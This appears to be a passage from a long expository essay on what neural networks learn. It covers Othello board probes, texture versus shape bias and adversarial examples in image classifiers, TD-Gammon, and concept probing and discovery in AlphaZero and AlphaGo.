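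Simple probes of the record did badly at first because they were set up to detect black and white discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that such probes worked well when set up to detect "mine" and "yours" instead, meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. A person would not expect this arrangement, but it suits a network that has to predict moves for both sides, since the same rule then applies on every turn.

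Differences in training data explain part of the contrast with the taxi networks. In random play, any legal move may come next, so a network can predict well only if it tracks nearly the whole board. A network that predicts sensible taxi routes can ignore most streets, and one that predicts the path of an orbit can ignore the force altogether. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found support for this when they applied their tests to two Othello networks. The one trained on random games passed, and the one trained on championship games, where good players avoid most legal moves, failed. The championship collection was also much smaller, with about 140,000 games, so the lack of variety may not be the only reason that network failed. But among the taxi networks too, one trained on random wanderings coped with detours much better than one trained on the shortest routes.

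The studies also set different standards. The Othello intervention shows that the network uses its record of the board to choose legal moves, but not that it would use the record for anything else. In their 2025 paper, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained Othello networks further on new questions about the board. The networks tended to treat two different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. A person who knows the position can count the discs to see who is ahead, but the network's training task did not include counting discs.

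## Image recognition: local patterns, whole shapes and adversarial examples

Researchers could test whether a network kept a record of an Othello board by checking the 64 squares one at a time. Photographs have no comparable list of things to check, so when networks began to recognise them well, people had to guess how they did it. Many guessed that the networks recognised images much as people do.

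The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small grids of weights across the whole picture to detect the same pattern at every position. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before, so its units respond to larger parts of the picture. In 2012 one such network, AlexNet, won the annual ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field adopted the method.

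Many researchers hoped that a network's early layers would find edges, its middle layers would combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and its last layers would combine parts into cars. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) calls this the shape hypothesis and lists the evidence for it. Images of what activates the later layers often show parts of objects. One team found that networks, like children, gave shape more weight than colour. People rely on shape more than on size or texture, which may be why they easily recognise line drawings and cave paintings.

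Networks did poorly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but lose its texture, yet they still recognised pictures in which researchers had destroyed the overall shape. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that could use small patches of a picture but not the relations between distant parts. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, from pictures 224 pixels wide, the right label was among its five best guesses 86.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the figure was 70.0%. These results show that a network can classify most ImageNet pictures without using whole shapes, though they don't show that ordinary networks work that way.

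### One small step for every pixel

An adversarial example is an input altered or built to make a system err where a person would not. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015) describes some early ones. Researchers slightly altered a photograph of a dog, and a network classified it as an ostrich. Another team, which included Jeff Clune, produced a pattern of wavy lines that a network labelled a starfish with at least 99.6% confidence.

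The simplest way to make one reuses the machinery of training. Training keeps the picture fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here *x* is the list of pixel values, *y* the correct label, *θ* the network's weights and *L* the loss. For each pixel, the gradient gives how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign, and brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount *ε*, whichever raises the loss. To make the network choose a particular wrong label, the attacker instead lowers the loss for that label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which a network classified a panda as a gibbon after a change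 too small to notice.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced this method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They thought it worked because networks behave too much like plain weighted sums. Suppose the score for "panda" were a weighted sum of 150,528 values (224 rows, 224 columns and three colours), each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a step of 1/255 is the smallest that an ordinary image file can record. If every value moves by one such step in the harmful direction, the score falls by

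$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

If the score is the logarithm of the odds, the odds of "panda" fall by a factor of more than 350. If the same steps go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by only about 0.015. A network can therefore handle random noise well but fail on a deliberate change of the same size. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but the method's success suggests that they act like one when the input changes only slightly. One network the three researchers attacked got 89.4% of the altered inputs wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

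The arithmetic explains why tiny changes can matter, but not why separately trained networks often make the same mistake. When Dileep George, who ran an AI company, pointed an unrelated phone app at the wavy lines, it also identified a starfish, even though the lighting and angle were different. Clune told Nautilus that "these neural networks all kind of agree what a school bus looks like", and that the images they agree on include many that no person would accept.

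### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks agree because they have found the same real patterns. By a *feature* they mean any rule that turns a picture into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

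$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is also *robust* if this remains true after the worst small change *δ* that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Suppose an animal's outline separates cats from dogs 90% of the time, and a faint brightness pattern of strength 0.01 separates them 95% of the time. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.02 can reverse the brightness pattern but can hardly alter the outline. Ordinary training doesn't account for attackers, so it favors a network that uses both.

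To test this, the researchers trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a class for each training photograph, changed its pixels slightly until the network put it in that class, and relabelled it to match. A photograph that people would still recognise as a dog might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on only these photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

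In one version they picked the new class at random, so the visible animal gave no information about the label. In the other they chose it by a fixed rule, such as changing every dog to a cat, so the visible animal always indicated the wrong label. They repeated both versions on a selection of ImageNet classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
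|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed scheme of new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The second network learned something about real cats from the alterations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats, and can't only have exploited flaws peculiar to the first network. The fixed scheme is the stronger evidence, because a network that relied on visible appearance would have learned to classify dogs as cats and scored close to zero.

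Ilyas and colleagues also took a network trained to withstand small changes and used it to build pictures that contained little besides the features it relied on. A new network trained on those pictures in the ordinary way was much harder to fool. They then compared five network designs. The designs that learned most from the relabelled photographs were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network, as one would expect if networks make the same mistakes because they rely on the same patterns.

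"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concluded that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". People decide which changes to a picture should not matter, and nothing in the data or the training objective conveys that decision to the network. The faint patterns the network uses are real, like the signs of a person's sex in a retinal photograph, which doctors had not used. An explanation of the network in terms of ears and tails will therefore leave out part of what it uses.

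### Features, bugs or both

The journal *Distill* published several replies to this work together. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the small alterations might add faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He trained a simple classifier that could use only these robust features. When trained on the random-label set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so some of that result does come from visible features. When trained on the fixed-scheme set, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so that result still stands.

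In a further reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) showed that the formal definition is too loose. Adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one produces a combination that counts as useful and fragile. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this but pointed out that such combinations can't explain the fixed-scheme result, because the alterations would reverse only the useless part and the network would learn the wrong label for the useful part.

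The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He altered pictures so that they fooled one network but not ten others trained in the same way from different random weights. Under one limit on the size of the changes, his pictures fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time. Pictures made by the standard method fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-scheme experiment with his pictures, the new network learned the wrong names for what the pictures showed and got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7% for the standard method.

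Nakkiran also constructed a case with no fragile features. The pictures were nearly all black or nearly all white, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A sensible rule could still classify the pictures correctly after a change of 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of them. The network was robust before it began to fit the wrong labels, but once it had fitted them, a change of 0.01 in the pixels was enough to change its answer on almost every test picture.

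Adversarial examples can therefore be features or bugs, depending on how one looks for them. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They had argued that networks would still be vulnerable if every bug were removed, and Nakkiran's results don't contradict that. His pictures even support their explanation of why networks share mistakes, since the alterations that a new network learned nothing from also failed to fool it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction, using "adversarial bugs" for blind spots in one set of weights.

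Researchers still disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small pieces of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could alter a few pixels there without changing the animal's overall appearance. If so, the networks are using familiar evidence but giving too much weight to its smallest parts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test, that real features should be as useful for learning about images as natural ones are, and concludes that the fragile ones fail it. Neither view contradicts the fixed-scheme result, which shows that the patterns predict labels in ordinary photographs. That result does not show what the patterns look like or how far their usefulness extends.

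### A cat with elephant skin

Adversarial changes are artificial, and the evidence so far doesn't settle whether networks recognise objects mostly by shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this directly with images whose shape and texture disagree. They used *style transfer*, software that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 images in 16 categories. The best-known one shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for this image.

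Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a flash of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers set aside answers that matched neither cue and calculated

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t},$$

where *n<sub>s</sub>* counts answers that matched the shape and *n<sub>t</sub>* answers that matched the texture. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. When the researchers asked another group of people to ignore shape and report the texture, they still often chose the shape.

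Next the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion, such as noise and low contrast, although its training pictures had included none of them. When it was tested on ordinary photographs, the right label was among its top five predictions 82.6% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 tested on the repainted pictures scored only 16.4% on the same measure.

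The preference for texture therefore came from the training pictures rather than from the design of the network. Geirhos and colleagues asked, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) that much simpler changes to the training pictures, such as blurring them or distorting their colours, also made networks rely more on shape.

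### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the test. Style transfer copied colours and bits of outline along with the texture, so a "texture" answer might depend on colour or outline. It also spread the texture over the background, so texture covered more of the picture than the shape did. The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have prompted them to match shapes.

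They also objected that preferring texture is different from needing it. A classifier might give two points to the category an image's texture suggests and one point to the category its shape suggests. Texture wins whenever the cues conflict, so the classifier's shape bias on the conflict test is 0%, which counts as complete texture bias. Yet if someone removes the texture, the classifier still gets the right answer every time from shape alone.

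Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6-by-6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the same 800 photographs. Each figure below is accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the intact ones.

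| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture, but only 28% when the images' small-scale arrangement was broken up. People also found that condition the hardest, but they kept 76%. Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's 28% without changing its design, although some other recent networks, such as EfficientNet, still kept as little as 24%. Networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

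By the researchers' own measures, a nearly identical setting of the smoothing filter left about half of the fine texture in place, so the 80% accuracy was achieved with reduced texture rather than none. Shuffling the tiles creates straight edges that never occur in photographs, and these edges alone could mislead a network. They may have contributed to the networks' errors, because the network limited to 33-pixel patches did well using pieces of roughly the same size as the tiles. Another ResNet-50 was also used to help select the test photographs, most of which it had classified very confidently. This probably made the intact pictures easy for networks, but it can't explain why networks did so much worse than people on the same pictures after shuffling.

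### How reliable is the conflict test?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the 2018 images and found many in which one cue was hard to recognise. In one image, an elephant texture hides the shape of a keyboard. They asked 88 people to name the cues and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

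That weakens the 2018 result for people more than the result for networks. If people couldn't tell what a texture was meant to be, they could do little but answer with the shape. People told to report the texture may also have kept reporting the shape because they couldn't name the texture, rather than because they couldn't ignore the shape.

The shape-bias score can also mislead. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Restricting answers to 16 categories can also hide a network's first choice. If that choice was "rabbit" and "rabbit" is not on the list, the network may be counted as having answered "cat". With the restricted list, CNNs on average identified 20% of the shapes and 30% of the textures, compared with 4% and 21% when all of ImageNet's labels were available. Removing the restriction therefore makes their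 preference for texture look stronger, but it also shows that they recognised few of the shapes.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with 6,000 images. It includes ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each network gets separate scores for shape and texture, based on how high it ranks the right label among all the labels. On average, CNNs put the right label first for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. The new test is a much better measure of whether a network can use each cue. But because it uses different objects for shape and texture, it is less informative about which cue a network would follow when a single object offers both. Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues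 for not fully accounting for low-level texture.

### Teaching with words

CLIP's closeness to people in the table might come from its captions. An ordinary label only names a class, and the loss penalizes mistaking a cat for a dog as much as mistaking it for a truck. A caption can supply some of the missing information about how classes are related. But CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the other networks, and two networks trained without captions, DeiT and Swin, kept 73% and 71% of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted.

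Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, isolated the effect of language better by adding it to ordinary training on labelled pictures. One of their methods gives a language model a short description of each class and encourages the vision network to treat two pictures as alike to the extent that their descriptions are alike:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N^2}\,\lVert S_{\text{vision}} - S_{\text{language}} \rVert^2$$

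Each *S* is a table of similarities between the *N* pictures in a batch, and *λ* sets how much the descriptions count. The other method passes the vision network's output through a fixed piece of a language model before the final classification.

The description method raised accuracy on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 58.7% to 65.6%. Both methods also reduced the errors caused by shortcuts. In one test, the training pictures showed water birds on water and land birds on land. When shown water birds on land, the ordinary network was right 12.5% of the time, the network with descriptions 18.2% and the network with the language-model piece 20.2%. In a similar test, accuracy on women without blonde hair rose from 27.7% to 47.7% with descriptions and 53.8% with the language-model piece. Even with these gains, the networks still misidentified about four out of five water birds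 on land, because they relied mostly on the background.

### Performance and competence

Some of these disputes are about networks and others are about how to run a fair test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates them using a distinction from Chomsky's linguistics. *Competence* is what a system knows or can do in principle, and *performance* is what it does in a given situation. Babies know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface, but their clumsiness hides this knowledge when they drop their toys. A fair test can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one of them sign language instead, and he never mastered its grammar.

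Firestone recommends that comparisons between people and machines give both the same limits and the same ways to answer or, where that is impossible, adapt the task to each. Many adversarial changes are invisible because of the limits of the eye or the screen, and some are too small for an ordinary display to show at all. One team designed changes to fool networks that received images processed by a simulated human retina. The altered cat images acquired doglike features, and people who glimpsed them often saw dogs. Firestone and a colleague had also tested the meaningless patterns that networks label with confidence. People would never call one of these patterns a crossword puzzle unprompted, but when they had to choose from a short list of the network's labels, they picked the network's answer more often than chance.

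In the 2018 test, people looked for a match among 16 silhouette icons, while the networks produced probabilities for 1,000 labels, which the researchers then sorted into the same 16 categories. A person torn between "cat" and "elephant" could decide by finding the cat's outline on the screen, but a network had no such prompt. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with words in alphabetical order and added a "not clear" button. They counted a network's answer only if its probability was above 50%, which works a little like that button. They changed the task at the same time, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 95.9% was due to the icons.

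The same principle applies to the complaint about restricted labels. It is fair to give a network and people the same 16 choices when comparing them, as Geirhos and colleagues tried to do, but finding out what the network normally recognises requires all 1,000 labels, as Kim and colleagues say.

Firestone attributed the preference for texture to training, since networks could learn to use shape when their training images required it. He gave one example of a difference that no such change in training removed. Nine CNNs learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. People and the networks chose between the same two answers, and sharper eyesight did not explain why people did better. These networks dated from the late 2010s, and current systems may not share this limitation.

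### What survives

The same CNN design went from 22% to 81% shape answers when its training pictures changed, so a preference for texture is not built into the design. The standard ResNet-50 and several other networks depend on local detail far more than people do, but this is hardly true of CLIP. Even for CLIP, an average equal to people's would not show that it uses the same procedure, since two systems can each keep 76% of their accuracy and fail on different pictures.

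The relabelled photographs are still the best evidence for a real difference. Limits of the eye and the screen may explain why people overlook the patterns in them, but not why a network would rely on those patterns rather than on an animal in plain view. A person who studied the set relabelled by a fixed scheme would learn that dogs are called cats, and would then get every ordinary photograph wrong. The network trained on that set got 43.7% of ordinary photographs right.

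## Self-play in Go and chess, and what people learned from it

The image networks learned from photographs that people had taken and labelled. A game program can learn without human examples, because the rules decide who has won. Samuel's draughts program learned partly from games against itself, but it could only reweight features that he had listed. Later programs started with random weights and learned their own features. If such a program gives weight to the same things as human players, it can't have copied them, and people may be able to learn from any differences.

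### Backgammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a neural network that taught itself backgammon. Backgammon is a race in which players move pieces according to dice rolls and can send an opponent's exposed piece back to the start. With 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, a search has to consider over 400 possibilities per turn. This made deep search like Deep Blue's infeasible, so TD-Gammon relied mainly on evaluating positions.

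On each turn, the network estimated how the game would end after every legal move and played the most promising one, for both sides. It then adjusted its weights *w* to bring its earlier estimates closer to its latest one:

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here *Y<sub>t</sub>* is the estimate at turn *t*, *α* sets the step size, and the gradient shows how each weight affects an estimate. *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. With *λ* = 0.5, the position two turns back gets a quarter of it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces *Y*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, so over many games wins and losses influence the estimates for the opening.

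At first both sides moved at random, and games often lasted hundreds or thousands of turns instead of the usual 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. Adding the previous program's hand-made features produced a much stronger player, which lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

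TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is often larger than the difference between a master's move and a poor one. It still chose well because the positions it compared on any one turn were similar, and its errors on them were similar too. If two positions are truly worth 0.20 and 0.15 points and the network scores them 0.32 and 0.27, it still picks the better one.

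For about 30 years, backgammon experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 nearly always used the 1 to "slot", leaving a lone piece on a valuable point where the opponent could hit it. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out the alternatives many times with random dice. The analysis favoured "splitting", or separating the two rearmost pieces. TD-Gammon played both sides, so any flaw in its judgement could have affected the result. But a few leading players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from competition.

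### The training loop

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, made tree search part of the training. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without training on human games. Its network has a policy output, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value output, which predicts the result. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo had used a separate network for each.

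Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each one follows moves that have a high probability or have led to good positions so far, until it reaches a new position, which the value output scores. Moves that keep scoring well get more visits, so the visit counts are usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Training then pushes the network towards the search and the final result by lowering

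$$L = -\sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + (z - v)^2,$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. For each move *a*, *π<sub>a</sub>* is its share of the visits and *p<sub>a</sub>* the probability the network gave it. The game's result is *z*, and *v* is the network's prediction of it.

Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 70% and 30%, but the search spends 200 visits on the first and 600 on the second. The targets are then 25% and 75%, and the first part of the loss is 0.99. If training brings the network to 50% each, that part falls to 0.69. The next search starts from this better guess and can search the important moves more deeply, which gives the network a better target again. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studied a version of AlphaZero that trained for a million steps, with an updated network taking over playing the games every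 1,000 steps.

Tesauro had warned that in games without dice, a program trained by self-play might keep to a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that works only against itself. AlphaZero's designers therefore chose the first thirty half-moves of each training game partly at random and added noise to the policy's move probabilities.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, counting both players' moves, AlphaGo put a black stone on the fifth line from the right edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Players traditionally avoided this kind of move because it lets the opponent secure territory along the edge.

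Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play the move. Google, which owned DeepMind, put the probability at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played the move anyway, because its search and its training on games against itself indicated that it would work. This is a small example of the same loop, in which the search overrules the first guess.

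The move astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, found the move odd at first and then beautiful, and said he had never seen a human play it. Fan later said on Google Arts & Culture that it "goes against all conventional teaching" and called it a moment of inspiration.

The 1-in-10,000 figure measures how unusual a move is, not how good it is, and most moves that people almost never play are blunders. People can still find moves this unusual. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. Move 37 is evidence that human players had neglected a good option, but researchers couldn't tell from a single move what AlphaGo had learned that people hadn't, so they had to look inside a network.

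### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took many of the concepts from the formulas in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player is in check, to matters of judgement, such as how safe the king is or how freely the pieces can move. For each concept, they trained simple probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They did this at every layer of many saved versions of the network, to find out where in the network the concept appeared and when in training.

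Probes recovered many of the concepts. In a 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues reported that a probe predicting Stockfish's overall score reached an *r*² above 0.75 halfway through the network's 20 layers. An *r*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which requires looking one move ahead. Accuracy for many concepts stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly.

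The researchers also used human concepts to predict the value output. The number and type of pieces mattered first. King safety, threats and mobility became important only around 32,000 steps, and the relative values of the pieces settled close to those in beginners' books after about 128,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, judged games between saved versions before seeing the other results and found a similar order. The version at 16,000 steps misjudged the value of pieces, the one at 32,000 judged it well, and later ones improved mainly at attacking and defending the king.

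However, AlphaZero narrowed its choice of first move during training, whereas human players widened theirs over time. White has 20 legal first moves, and at the start of training the network gave them about equal probability, a spread of log<sub>2</sub> 20 = 4.32 bits. By the end this had fallen to 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games before 1800, players nearly always advanced the pawn in front of the king (0.33 bits, or 1.3 moves), but by the late twentieth century the spread had grown to 1.87 bits, or 3.7 moves. The comparison is uneven because the human records come mostly from experts, while AlphaZero's include its play as a beginner.

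Different training runs of AlphaZero also came to favor different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening that grandmasters have studied for centuries, Black has two replies that many experts now consider equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply a probability nearly as high. Which reply a run favored depended on chance in training, as did the differences among the fifty image networks that were trained identically except for their random seeds.

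### What the probes could miss

A probe can succeed because the network contains something that is only correlated with the concept. In the Othello study, researchers addressed this by changing the network's record of one disc. Chess concepts are harder to separate. Suppose a queen stands between an enemy rook and her own king. Moving her out of the rook's reach puts the king in check, so researchers can't change whether the rook attacks the queen without also changing whether the king is in check. Editing the network's internal activity avoids that problem but may produce a state that never occurs in play, which would make the network's output hard to interpret.

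A probe's failure to find a concept is also hard to interpret. The probes could use only a few of the 16,384 numbers in each layer, so they might miss a concept spread over many squares. This may be why they often did badly on concepts about pawns, the most numerous pieces. If a probe can't reproduce Stockfish's score for threats, the network may not account for threats, or it may just weight them differently than Stockfish does.

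Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong, it rated 12 too highly for White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network's evaluation has to account for some of the moves that would follow.

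The larger limitation is that a probe for a human concept can detect only that concept. Probe accuracy mostly stopped rising after the tenth layer, and when McGrath and colleagues broke the activity of later layers into components without using human concepts, they could not explain most of the components. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes for six strategic concepts were up to 85% accurate in its early layers and typically 50–65% accurate by the fifteenth of its 18 layers.

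Lomasov and colleagues call the deep layers "alien", but the network could also have stored the same concepts in a form their probes couldn't read. They also tested probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Accuracy on knight outposts, squares where a knight is hard to dislodge, fell from 84% to 72%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but they had trained those probes on ordinary chess, which may explain part of the drop.

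### Looking for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find knowledge encoded in AlphaZero that people lack, and to teach it to grandmasters. They write *H* for human knowledge and *M* for the machine's. Probes for human concepts explore the overlap, *M* ∩ *H*, whereas this study looked for *M* − *H*.

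They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which a stronger and a slightly weaker version of the network preferred different moves. In each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero chooses and others that it rejects. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the choice and that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, a list of numbers *v*. If *z*<sup>+</sup> is the activity along the chosen line and *z*<sup>−</sup> the activity along a rejected one, the condition is

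$$v \cdot z^+_t \;\ge\; v \cdot z^-_t \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

In an invented example, suppose the activity at each step consists of two numbers. They are (3, 1) and then (4, 1) on the chosen line, and (1, 2) and then (2, 1) on the rejected one. The vector *v* = (1, 0) scores the chosen line 3 and 4 and the rejected line 1 and 2. The chosen line scores higher at both steps, so the first number could represent the concept. The real method compares several rejected lines at once and is designed to find vectors with few non-zero entries. When a plan works by preventing something, the chosen line must score lower instead.

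This produces many vectors that are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether the concept a vector represents could be taught. For each vector, they found other positions that fit it and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. A vector passed if this helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

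The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main directions of activity in each set, *u<sup>h</sup>* and *u<sup>a</sup>*. They then measured how well each set could rebuild the vector:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u^h_i\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u^a_i\Big\rVert^2$$

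A positive score means that the vector can be rebuilt more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every number of directions *k* they tested, which removed 27.1% of the vectors left after the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. The test is objective, but it measures what appears in human games, not what people know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom get to use could pass.

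### A queen retreats

One of the surviving concepts involves moving pieces from one side of the board to the other. In the example position, White's queen and rook are aimed at Black's weakened king on the right-hand side. Most strong players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn there with the rook, as did the grandmaster who saw this position. The capture only equalises, because White can't break through.

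AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, withdrawing the queen to White's back row. From there the queen can go to c4, on the left of the centre, while a rook and a bishop regroup and a central pawn advances. The plan takes the pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to reorganise, both of which chess teachers warn against. AlphaZero calculates that this is the only way for White to keep an advantage. Schut and colleagues suggest in their 2023 preprint that people are primed to keep attacking where their pieces already stand, and that AlphaZero changes plans more easily.

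Every element of this plan is familiar to a grandmaster, as is every element of another concept. In one position illustrating that concept, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to induce Black to advance a pawn one square, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it directly. The pawn's advance lets White later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The combination of these elements seems to be new, and so does considering it.

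Some differences come from the aim of training. In one drawn position, AlphaZero immediately forced a draw. A grandmaster called this the worst choice in practice, because other moves were just as safe and gave a human opponent chances to make a mistake. AlphaZero had learned from games against an equal, and nothing in its training rewarded making the game difficult for a weaker player.

### Four grandmasters

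The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores are anonymous.

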